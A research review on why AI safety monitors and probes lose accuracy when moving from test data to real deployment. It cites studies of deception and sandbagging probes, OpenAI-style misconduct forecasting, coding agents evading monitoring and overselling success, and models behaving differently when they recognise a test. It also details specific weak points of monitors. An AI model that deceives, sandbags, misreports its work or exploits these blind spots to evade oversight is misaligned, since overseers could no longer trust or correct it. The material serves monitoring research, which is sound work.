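Because a text has so many features, a classifier trained to tell generated text from real text may succeed almost every time, which makes the weights extreme. Suppose the classifier gives 990 of 1,000 harmful validation inputs a 1% chance of being real and the other 10 a 99% chance. Each of the 990 gets a weight of about 0.01, and each of the 10 gets a weight of 99. Those 10 inputs make up 99% of the total weight, so if the monitor misses one more of them, the estimated miss rate rises by almost 10 percentage points.

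The effective sample size summarises this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

It is roughly the number of equally weighted inputs that would give an estimate of the same precision.

| Weights on 1,000 harmful inputs | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| All equal | 1,000 |
| 900 short inputs at 5/9, 100 long inputs at 5 | 360 |
| 990 inputs at about 0.01, 10 inputs at 99 | 10 |

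If the classifier separates the two sets perfectly, they don't overlap, and reweighting can't estimate the monitor's error rates on the new population. The classifier may be relying on a trivial difference, such as punctuation that the generator uses more often but that doesn't affect the monitor. The weights would be just as extreme, because they depend on how the populations differ, whether or not the difference affects the monitor.

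The usual remedy is to describe each input by a few coarse features, such as its language, length and topic. The populations then overlap, but the label condition has to hold for those features alone. Adding features makes the label condition more plausible but overlap less plausible. *Doubly Robust Augmented Model Accuracy Transfer Inference with High Dimensional Features* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem for a genetic model of diabetes risk. People with the same few genetic markers may have different risks in two groups of patients. The researchers therefore adjust for enough other items in the medical records to make it reasonable to assume that patients with the same records have the same risk in both groups.

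The doubly robust estimator works with more features than patients, but only under the assumption that few of the features matter. It gave nearly unbiased estimates in simulations. A monitor's developer would have to defend a similar assumption about text.

Another approach compresses the features instead of discarding them. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reduces each patient's record to two numbers, one that predicts which population the patient belongs to and one that predicts the disease. The method computes weights from these, uses the weighted source patients to estimate how likely the disease is at each score in the target population, and applies those probabilities to the unlabelled target patients. Plain weighting is imprecise when few patients are labelled because it uses only those patients,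 but this method also uses the unlabelled ones. It is also doubly robust. An operator could compress text in a similar way, but the method would not correct for any difference between the populations that neither number captures.

### How much of the difference does reweighting explain?

Researchers can check these methods when they have labels from both populations. They withhold the target population's labels, predict the result, and compare the prediction with the actual result. The largest such checks come from social science and from tables of census and traffic data, not from safety monitors.

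*Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, the paper took the full data from one and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, gender, education and political views, from the other. It then calculated a range that should contain the second site's result 95% of the time. Ranges that ignored the differences between sites contained the result less often than that. Adjusting for the participants' characteristics didn't fix this, and sometimes made it worse, because the adjusted ranges understated the remaining uncertainty. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variation between sites.

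Studies of classifiers have found similar results to these studies of treatment effects. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) examined 169 pairs of populations between which a classifier lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy. It divided each loss into a part due to a different mix of inputs, which reweighting can address, and a part due to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. The changed relation caused most of the loss in at least 80% of the pairs. For example, a model that predicted income from census data lost 10.3 points when moved from California to Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from the changed relation. A later version of the work, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), covers eight datasets and reaches the same conclusion. It also finds that training methods designed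 to withstand such changes did no better than ordinary ones.

Reweighting may work better for text than for tables. Liu and colleagues suggest that the relation between inputs and labels changes so often in tables because important variables are missing, such as the cost of living in the income example. They expect it to be more stable for text and images, which usually contain most of what a person needs to label them, unless the labels are noisy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues, in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, likewise find changed relations more common in tables and changed inputs more common in images. But an operator who reduces each text to its language, length and topic discards most of the information needed to label it, so reweighting by those features is likely to leave much of the difference in error rates unexplained.

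Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler used the measured features differently, to set a range around the reweighted estimate. They found that the difference between two sites that the features did not explain was usually no larger than the difference in the features, when both were measured in standard deviations. They therefore added a margin on each side of the reweighted estimate, equal to the difference in the features multiplied by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the features do not explain. These ranges contained the true result about 95% of the time for most of the experiments and were much narrower than worst-case ranges.

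Even this margin would be wide for a monitor with a low false-positive rate. If the reweighted rate is 1%, whether the monitor flags a given harmless input has a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If the harmless inputs on two services differ by 0.1 standard deviations on average, the margin is about one point, so the false-positive rate could be anywhere from roughly 0% to 2%.

The method also assumes that populations differ because of many small accidents, like the slight differences that arise when several laboratories try to run the same experiment. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler warn against using it when the recruitment strategy changes, for example from university students to middle-aged people. The method might suit two similar chat services, but replacing a generator with real users deliberately changes where the inputs come from, as a new recruitment strategy does.

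## How have monitors performed when the source of their inputs changed?

Researchers have tested monitors on new inputs by replacing generated text with human-written text, making the inputs much longer, and holding out whole datasets. Anthropic has also run its classifiers on live traffic. In many of these tests, the monitor still ranked most harmful inputs above most harmless ones, but its error rates at a fixed threshold were often several times higher or lower than before. Most of the experiments changed the author, topic and format together, so they are better evidence of how much error rates can change than of why they change.

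### From generated text to human text

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes only on text generated by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. Five contain text from people, including requests to AI assistants, medical notes, and conversations between doctors and patients. The sixth contains generated examples of an AI system using software tools. They used parts of four of the six datasets to compare probe designs and kept the other two entirely for the final test.

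The average AUC on the test sets was above 0.91, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, and the best language model used as a monitor caught 55%. AUC can be high even so, because it averages the share caught over all false-positive rates, and rates of 1% or less are a small part of that range. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first filter. An operator might then accept a false-positive rate of 20–40%, because a stronger monitor would check every flag.

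Even the 43% is probably optimistic for real traffic. The researchers appear to have picked the threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on the test data, but an operator has to choose one beforehand. The test sets also lacked ambiguous conversations, where the spectrum effect makes errors more likely. GPT-4o both wrote the training text and labelled the test sets, so a probe could score well by learning what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but report that people who labelled a sample mostly agreed with GPT-4o, sometimes more than they agreed with one another.

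Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so about 98% of the probe's flags would be correct at this threshold. If only 1 in 100 conversations were high-stakes, 30% of its flags would be correct.

Single words or phrases could distort the probe's scores. It flagged a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score in serious situations. The researchers attribute this to how their generated examples signalled low stakes.

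A few examples from the target population helped a great deal. The researchers took a probe trained on generated text and trained it further on labelled conversations from the same datasets as the test, half of them high-stakes. Training on 32 conversations improved the average AUC, and with more, the probe outperformed the strongest prompted model. Even with 256 target examples, a probe trained on both these and the generated text did better than one trained on the target examples alone. But where high-stakes conversations are rare, an operator would have to label a great many conversations to find the 16 high-stakes ones needed for a set of 32.

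Gao used data from the same benchmark but set the threshold in advance. A monitor that combined a probe with word-based features had an AUC of 0.957. At a threshold meant to keep false positives below 5%, it caught 64% of high-stakes cases, with a false-positive rate of only 0.7%. That low rate does not suggest that the population had changed, because Gao had just 69 harmless cases for setting the threshold and used a rule designed to limit false positives when samples are small, which also increases misses.

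On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for AI agents, false alarms instead exceeded the intended rate. Each case consisted of ten attempts at a task, and a flag on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in at most 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20.0%, depending on the monitor. Gao calculates that a rate of at least 18.7% would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the cases used to set the threshold and the test cases came from the same population. Both sets came from the same benchmark but contained different tasks. The size of the increase is uncertain because only 75 test cases included harmless attempts.

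### Does generated text make transfer look easier?

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, compared how well activation probes transfer between kinds of conversation in generated text and in real text. The probes were meant to detect three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Each concept covered four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical notes or general requests to an assistant. A probe was trained on one kind and tested on the others.

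| What the probe detects | AUC on other kinds, generated text | AUC on other kinds, real text |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Probes transferred worse on real text than on generated text for all three concepts. A developer who tests a probe across several kinds of generated conversation will therefore probably overestimate its robustness. One likely reason for the difference is that a generator writes every kind in a similar style, so the kinds differ less than kinds of real conversation do. A shortage of real examples is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since there were more real examples than generated ones for high-stakes situations.

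The choice of generator mattered less than the kinds of conversation it produced. Checkervarty used four generators and measured how many examples a probe needed to reach half its eventual improvement. The concept and the test dataset accounted for 42–45% of the variation in that number. The generator, the monitored model and the level of detail in the generator's instructions together accounted for less than 10%.

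Some concepts also need much broader coverage in the training examples than others. When Checkervarty removed the generated examples written for a particular test dataset, the remaining examples gave 95% of the improvement for high-stakes situations, but only about two thirds for following instructions. When the generator received only a general description of the instruction concept, the probe's average AUC was 0.71 even with 590 examples. Probes trained directly on the test datasets reached 0.98, so the generated examples were limiting performance. All these figures are AUCs on balanced test sets, so they don't measure performance at a fixed threshold.

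### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues built probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes and set the thresholds on short inputs, then tested the probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens. They tested prompted language models on the same inputs.

| Monitor | Miss rate, short inputs | Miss rate, long inputs | False-positive rate, short inputs | False-positive rate, long inputs |
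|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

An attention probe scores every token and takes a weighted average of the scores. In a very long input, the harmful part may be so small that harmless text dominates the average. This probe's miss rate therefore rose from 10% to 88% on such inputs.

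MultiMax scoring uses the highest token scores instead of an average, so a short harmful passage is enough to trigger a flag, however long the input is. But longer harmless inputs have more tokens that could score high by accident. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, the monitor would flag 0.1% of harmless inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. In the experiment, MultiMax scoring missed none of the long harmful inputs but flagged 44% of the long harmless ones.

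The researchers found two fixes. The first, a rolling-window probe, needs no long inputs in training. It averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less influence but a short harmful passage still counts. The second was to train an ordinary attention probe on long inputs, which worked slightly better but took 22 times the resources to train. An automated search for new designs also produced a probe trained only on short inputs that had a miss rate of 4.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.7% on long ones.

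Neither repair made the error rates stable in other respects. The rolling-window probe still missed 26% of harmful requests in conversations with several turns, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29%. The false-positive rate also varied by subject. The rolling-window probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, so it would probably raise many more false alarms in a service for security professionals than in a general coding assistant.

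The long inputs were also artificial. Kramár and colleagues made them by combining short requests with large amounts of public code, and real users may write long inputs quite differently. The long harmful inputs came from different requests than the short ones, so harder requests could explain some of the rise in misses. But this can't be the main explanation, because several other monitors caught nearly all the long harmful inputs. The exact figures for each design are also uncertain, because the researchers trained every probe 100 times and kept the version that did best on validation data.

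### Holding out whole datasets

Developers often estimate a classifier's performance by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on each part. If the data come from several datasets, each dataset usually appears in both the training and the test data. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead held out one whole dataset at a time.

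The study covered 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, 47% of them malicious. A simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when tested on datasets excluded from its training. The loss ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points across four language models. Accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another, although the two figures for each dataset come from different samples.

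The error rates at a fixed threshold varied even more. On unseen datasets, the Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in one general collection but 17% of the emails in a collection from the energy company Enron. It missed 1% of the malicious prompts in one dataset and 57% in another. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, missed all of the malicious prompts in the first of those two datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a dataset easy for one probe will be easy for another.

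A probe can do well in cross-validation by learning to recognise which dataset an input came from. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious or entirely harmless. If every email in the training data comes from a harmless dataset, for example, email formatting predicts that an input is harmless. This shortcut works on new samples from the same datasets, but it can fail on a malicious email from another source.

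Fomin tested whether such shortcuts were available by training a separate classifier to identify which dataset an input came from, using the activations. It was right 89% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as many separate features, ideally one for each concept.

Fomin then measured how the weights of the harm classifier's 50 most heavily weighted autoencoder features changed when one dataset was left out of training. A feature counted as a shortcut if leaving out any one dataset cut its weight by at least half or reversed the weight's sign. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features (28%) were shortcuts, though other reasonable cut-offs gave proportions from 14% to 56%.

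The same problem could easily arise when a developer combines generated harmful requests with harmless requests from real users. Whether a request was generated then perfectly predicts its label, so a monitor can separate the two classes by the generator's style. Its error rates would be very low on a test set built the same way, but it might miss harmful requests written by people.

Fomin tried seven remedies, and none came close to closing the gap. They included training the probe so that a second classifier could not identify the dataset, giving some examples more weight, balancing the classes, and removing the shortcut features. The changes in accuracy on held-out datasets ranged from −1.75 to +0.7 percentage points. Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively, so a better-tuned version of one of them might still work.

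Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset caused the largest fall in accuracy. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The targeted removal raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset and lowered it by 34 on another. Fomin concludes that the information about the dataset partly overlaps with the information about harm, so a developer can't simply delete one and keep the other.

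Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap, and Fomin does not claim that they cause it. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried similar information. The gap was also large for datasets that contained both malicious and harmless prompts, where recognising the dataset is not enough to tell whether a prompt is malicious. Holding out datasets can be too lenient a test. If a developer made all the datasets in a similar way, the held-out one will resemble the others more than real traffic does.

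### Deception probes

Probes for detecting deception by an AI system are the clearest cases in which even the ranking fails to transfer. *Rift* (2026) is only weak evidence to the contrary, because it changed the topic of the inputs but not their format. Its probes learned from false statements about one subject, such as geography, and were tested on another, such as science. All six combinations gave a perfect AUC of 1.000, but every example followed the same template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template's surface structure.

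*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports larger differences. Two of its three tests concern concealing insider trading, and the third concerns sandbagging, where an AI system deliberately performs worse than it can.

| Test | AUC of a probe trained on other data | AUC of a probe trained on the same kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, "Confirm" | 0.874 | 0.936 |
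| Insider trading, "Report" | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The last column shows that the activations contained enough information to detect deception in all three tests. The probes trained on other data had learned to use the wrong parts of the activations.

Results on small models have been worse still. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. A later test used Apollo's datasets with five models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes had an average AUC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.47 on other datasets, which is no better than guessing. After training on role-playing dialogues, they had AUCs of 0.16 to 0.27 on sandbagging, so they usually gave the honest answer the higher deception score. Reversing the scores would help, but an operator would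 need labelled examples from the new population to know that this was necessary.

The reversal may have come partly from a difference in format, since the role-playing data were free conversation and the sandbagging data were multiple-choice answers. The 70-billion-parameter model had also written all the responses, so the smaller models were processing another model's deception rather than their own.

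Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, tried to find features of deception that transfer better between datasets. They had a model answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a fact checker. They found the three directions along which the characters' average activations differed most, and trained probes on the activations' coordinates along those directions instead of the full activations. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets, although it sometimes reduced accuracy on new examples from the training dataset. The results were similar for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models had only 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some test sets contained as few as 22 examples, so it is too early to know whether the method would work for a large deployed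 model.

### From test sets to live traffic

Anthropic has published the most direct evidence on how classifiers trained largely on generated text perform on natural traffic. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues described in 2025 refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai because the researchers had put robustness ahead of usability. They then generated a wider range of harmless training examples and adjusted the thresholds, which reduced false positives to about 1.74%. A separate version that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

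The researchers had set the thresholds for the chemical-weapons version using a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful and WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Among other limits, they allowed refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations to rise by at most 0.5 points. The 0.38-point increase in production was within this limit, so the change from WildChat to live traffic caused no obvious problem in this case.

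Cunningham and colleagues tested a later system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. The system ran as a shadow deployment, alongside the product but without affecting users, and flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure covers all queries, so some of the flags may have been correct.

The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement in the classifiers. The earlier figure is an increase over the refusals of an unguarded model, while the later one is a share of all queries. The thresholds also differed. When Cunningham and colleagues built a system of the older design and set it to flag 0.1% of WildChat, it flagged 0.073% of production traffic, so the older design already gets most of the way from 0.38% to 0.05%. Two other designs with thresholds based on the same 0.1% target flagged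 0.038% and 0.036%. The flag rate therefore fell between WildChat and production, by a factor of between about 1.4 and 2.8.

None of these figures measures misses on live traffic. Anthropic measured misses using generated prompts and attacks by people it had recruited, so only the false-positive rate describes real users. Sharma and colleagues report, for example, that 4.4% of 10,000 generated attack prompts succeeded against the guarded model.

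False positives are much easier to find in natural traffic than misses, because every false positive is among the flagged queries. Suppose a service receives a million queries, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor flags 500. Reviewers can read all 500 and count the false positives. If the monitor misses 20% of the harmful queries, the 20 it misses are among the 999,500 unflagged queries, and reviewers would have to read about 50,000 of those to find one.

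The flag rate would give little warning if misses became more common. If the miss rate rose from 20% to 80%, the number of flags would fall from 500 to 440, and a small change in the harmless traffic could have the same effect. Users who are wrongly refused may complain, but someone who wanted a harmful answer and got it has no reason to report it.

### Why a ranking can survive when error rates change

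A monitor's AUC depends only on the order of its scores. If every score rises or falls by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but different inputs cross the threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful inputs follow bell curves with averages of 0 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Scores in the target population | AUC | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
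|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the source | 0.98 | 1% | 25% |
| All higher by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 5% |
| All lower by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 63% |

The results on long inputs resemble the last two rows. The attention probe flagged almost no inputs, as if its scores had fallen, and MultiMax scoring flagged far too many, as if its scores had risen. The error rates at a single threshold can't confirm that the scores simply shifted, because they don't show whether the long harmful inputs still scored higher than the long harmless ones.

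Changing the monitored model can have the same effect even if the inputs don't change. Shire and Kim (2026) found in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that one update raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no update in their main comparison changed the AUC by more than 0.0058.

The evidence is less clear for changes in the inputs, because few studies report both AUC and error rates at a chosen threshold for the same change. McKenzie and colleagues and the studies of deception probes mainly report AUC, while Kramár and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues report error rates. Fomin reports both, but the AUC of 0.912 combines predictions from many held-out datasets. If scores shift upwards in one dataset and downwards in another, the combined AUC falls even if the probe ranks the prompts within each dataset as well as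 before. Part of the apparent loss in ranking may therefore come from the same shifts in scores that change the error rates.

The size of the change also depends on how different the new inputs are. Between collections of real chat conversations, false-positive or flag rates changed by factors of roughly 1.5 to 4, in both Anthropic's tests and Karne's comparison of WildChat with LMSYS-Chat-1M. When inputs became very long, one miss rate rose almost ninefold and one false-positive rate rose more than twentyfold.

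If a monitor still ranks harmful inputs above harmless ones, an operator can recover much of the lost performance by choosing a new threshold on harmless inputs from the target population. In the example where all scores fell by 1, lowering the threshold by 1 restores both original error rates. Changing the threshold cannot fix a monitor that no longer ranks inputs well. A probe with an AUC of 0.606, like the one in the sandbagging test, would catch less than 3% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1% if its scores again followed bell curves of equal width.

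## Can rates measured on stand-in conversations predict rates in deployment?

A new model has no users before release, so its developer has to test any monitor of the model's own conduct on stand-ins, such as invented scenarios or old conversations with an earlier model. The monitor's precision depends on how often the model misbehaves in use, and the stand-ins may misrepresent that rate. The model may also recognise a test and behave differently, in which case the developer measures the monitor's errors on conduct unlike the model's conduct in deployment.

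### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that OpenAI uses to forecast misconduct. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
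3. Search the replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, and add any to the list of categories.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each category and have a language model grade every reply. The share it marks is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

The researchers applied this to ChatGPT, using about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

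The new model writes the replies, so the model version is the same in the source and the target. The two can still differ because users may send the new model different messages, and the simulated product may not work exactly like the real one, for example when the model searches the web. To separate these effects, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own later traffic. Any gap between those replies and GPT-5.4's real ones must come from the simulated setting, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

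That is encouraging because a developer can repair a simulation but can't control what users type. But these models followed one another within months on the same product, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold when a model gains major new abilities.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The researchers compared their forecasts with a baseline of "challenging prompts", real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Among categories whose rate in production changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, and the baseline did so 54% of the time.

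These percentages come from 13 comparisons, of which the simulation got 12 right and the baseline 7. The comparisons are all about disallowed content and combine three releases. Only four concern GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right and the baseline two. For the other nine, the researchers made the predictions after the fact. Three of the baseline's six failures were for extremist content, where no model had given an unsafe answer to any challenging prompt, so the baseline predicted no change. For changes smaller than 1.5-fold, the baseline did slightly better, getting 9 of 14 right against the simulation's 8.

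Williams and colleagues publicly preregistered hypotheses for GPT-5.4 about the error in the predicted rates, not the direction of change. They revised the forecasts after the release but before looking at the production results. After seeing those results, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. In the corrected analysis, the simulation was more accurate than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because of when they made the corrections. The forecasts registered before the release showed no significant advantage for the simulation (p = 0.13).

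Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than the simplest forecast, which is that each kind of misconduct will stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was not significantly lower (p = 0.66). It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times but in only 3 of the 9 others, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

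In one of the categories, the model lies about what its tools returned. In another, "calculator hacking", it uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The precision figures below are for a hypothetical monitor that misses 15% of each kind of misconduct and wrongly flags 1% of other replies.

| Source of the base rate | Lying about tools, per 100,000 replies | Monitor's precision | Calculator hacking, per 100,000 replies | Monitor's precision |
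|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in production | 206.8 | 15% | 35.2 | 2.9% |
| Simulation | 198.2 | 14% | 1.7 | 0.1% |
| Previous model's rate | 65.0 | 5% | 11.0 | 0.9% |

For lying about tools, the simulation would have given a developer almost the right precision, while the old rate would have been off by a factor of three. For calculator hacking, the forecast was too low by a factor of 21 and also got the direction wrong.

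Across all three releases, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Some kinds of misconduct are hundreds of times as common as others, so the correlation can be this high even when the predicted rate for a single category is several times too high or too low. A simulation is also likely to miss very rare misconduct. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case.

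### Public conversations as a substitute

Researchers outside the company can't replay private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested whether WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, could substitute for them. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of the WildChat conversations, graded the replies in 19 categories and compared the results with production rates.

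The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate 95% of the time. If the forecast from WildChat is 20 cases per 100,000 replies, the production rate could plausibly be from 2 to 220. The imaginary monitor's precision would then be between about 0.2% and 16%. Forecasts this accurate are good enough to tell common misconduct from rare misconduct, but not to decide how many reviewers to hire.

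WildChat was much less useful for the six categories most closely tied to agentic use, in which a model works through a task with tools. These categories include lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other categories. They also report an average error of only 3.6 times across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six, so the two figures must come from different calculations. A few extreme forecasts may account for much of the 37-fold difference. Errors were also significantly larger for the agentic categories on a second measure, which allows for the small number of cases.

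Missing overlap is the most natural explanation. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Reweighting such conversations cannot make them represent a coding task with hundreds of tool calls. But differences between the simulated and the real product could cause similar errors, as they apparently did for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors in their ChatGPT forecasts arose mainly because they generated the replies with a different system from the one used in production, a mismatch they have since corrected. Imitating tools is a separate difficulty that newer public conversations alone would not remove, because a tool's result can depend on files and services outside the conversation.

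The researchers tested a more realistic imitation on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to a coding agent. GPT-5.4 simulated the tools, with access to the original results, a copy of the code from the right date, records of other tool calls and read-only network services. GPT-5.4 was also the judge, and had to pick the real continuation when shown a real one and a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources, and guessing would give 50%. Because the same model did both jobs, it may have overlooked flaws that a different model would notice.

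Even a company's private records may not cover a new use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks, which OpenAI first gave to a limited group of its staff. These staff saw failures that none of the existing pre-release tests had captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests.

Agentic misconduct may also be far more common than the chat figures suggest. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overselling success in around 2% of sessions each. At a 2% base rate, the imaginary monitor would have a precision of 63%. The comparison with chat is loose because a session contains many replies, giving the agent many chances to misbehave.

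### A grader shared by both populations

In OpenAI's comparisons, GPT-5 graded both the simulated replies and the real ones, so the forecast and the "actual" rate are both shares of replies that GPT-5 marked, not true rates of misconduct. Reading these shares as misconduct rates assumes that GPT-5 grades accurately. If their ratio is used to measure the forecast's error, the assumption is that GPT-5 errs equally often on simulated and real replies, though even equal error rates don't guarantee that the ratio is accurate.

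Suppose the grader catches 80% of misconduct and wrongly marks 50 of every 100,000 innocent replies, in the simulation and in production alike.

| Per 100,000 replies | Simulation | Production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True misconduct | 20 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Misconduct the grader marks | 16 | 48 | 3.0 |
| Innocent replies the grader marks | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| All marked replies | 66 | 98 | 1.5 |

The forecast is wrong by a factor of 3 but seems to be wrong by a factor of only 1.5, because false positives add the same amount to both the forecast rate and the measured rate. This distortion is greatest for the rarest categories. In production, the grader marked 4.6 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies as extremist. Its false-positive rate there can't have been much above 0.005%, or it would have marked more replies, but even a rate that low could mean that every marked reply was a false positive.

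If the grader catches only a fifth of the misconduct in both populations, the ratio between the two measured rates is correct, but each is a fifth of the true rate, so an operator would underestimate the monitor's precision. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of misconduct, the measured rate of that misconduct would be zero in both populations, and the forecast would look perfect.

The grader may also err more in one population. If it catches 80% of 100 cases in the simulation and 40% of 200 cases in production, it marks 80 in each. A grader is itself a monitor, so its error rates carry over under the same conditions as any other monitor's. It judges identical replies alike, but harder cases may be more common in one population. This is a bigger worry with WildChat than with recent ChatGPT conversations, which resemble the new model's traffic more closely.

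Within each category, Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models by how often they misbehaved, once on WildChat and once in production, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. A fixed false-positive rate for each category could not produce this agreement, because it would raise every model's rate by the same amount. The grader could still produce it by misclassifying a model's writing style as misconduct in both places.

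Sheahan and Carroll raise a related concern about a separate comparison of 15 models from four companies, in which an OpenAI judge may have been "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with a second judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. But the second judge was also an OpenAI model, and two judges can rank the models the same way while both are wrong about the rates. Human labels on a sample from each population would be a stronger check.

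### When the model recognises a test

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* counts a model's recognition of a test as another reason a result may not hold elsewhere. A selection diagram represents this with an arrow from S to the model's behavior, because the populations differ in how much a conversation looks like a test. That difference affects what the model believes about its situation, and so what it does.

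A model's belief that a scenario isn't real may change only how often it misbehaves, which a new base rate corrects. If the belief also changes how the model misbehaves, neither of the monitor's error rates carries over. For example, a model might cheat openly in a scenario it takes for a game, where the monitor would catch it easily, but cheat more discreetly at real work. The operator can't adjust for the belief, because the model's written reasoning reveals it only some of the time.

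Williams and colleagues measured signs of recognition in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Sign of recognition | Production | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, calls the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| The model reasons about how someone is overseeing or grading it | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |
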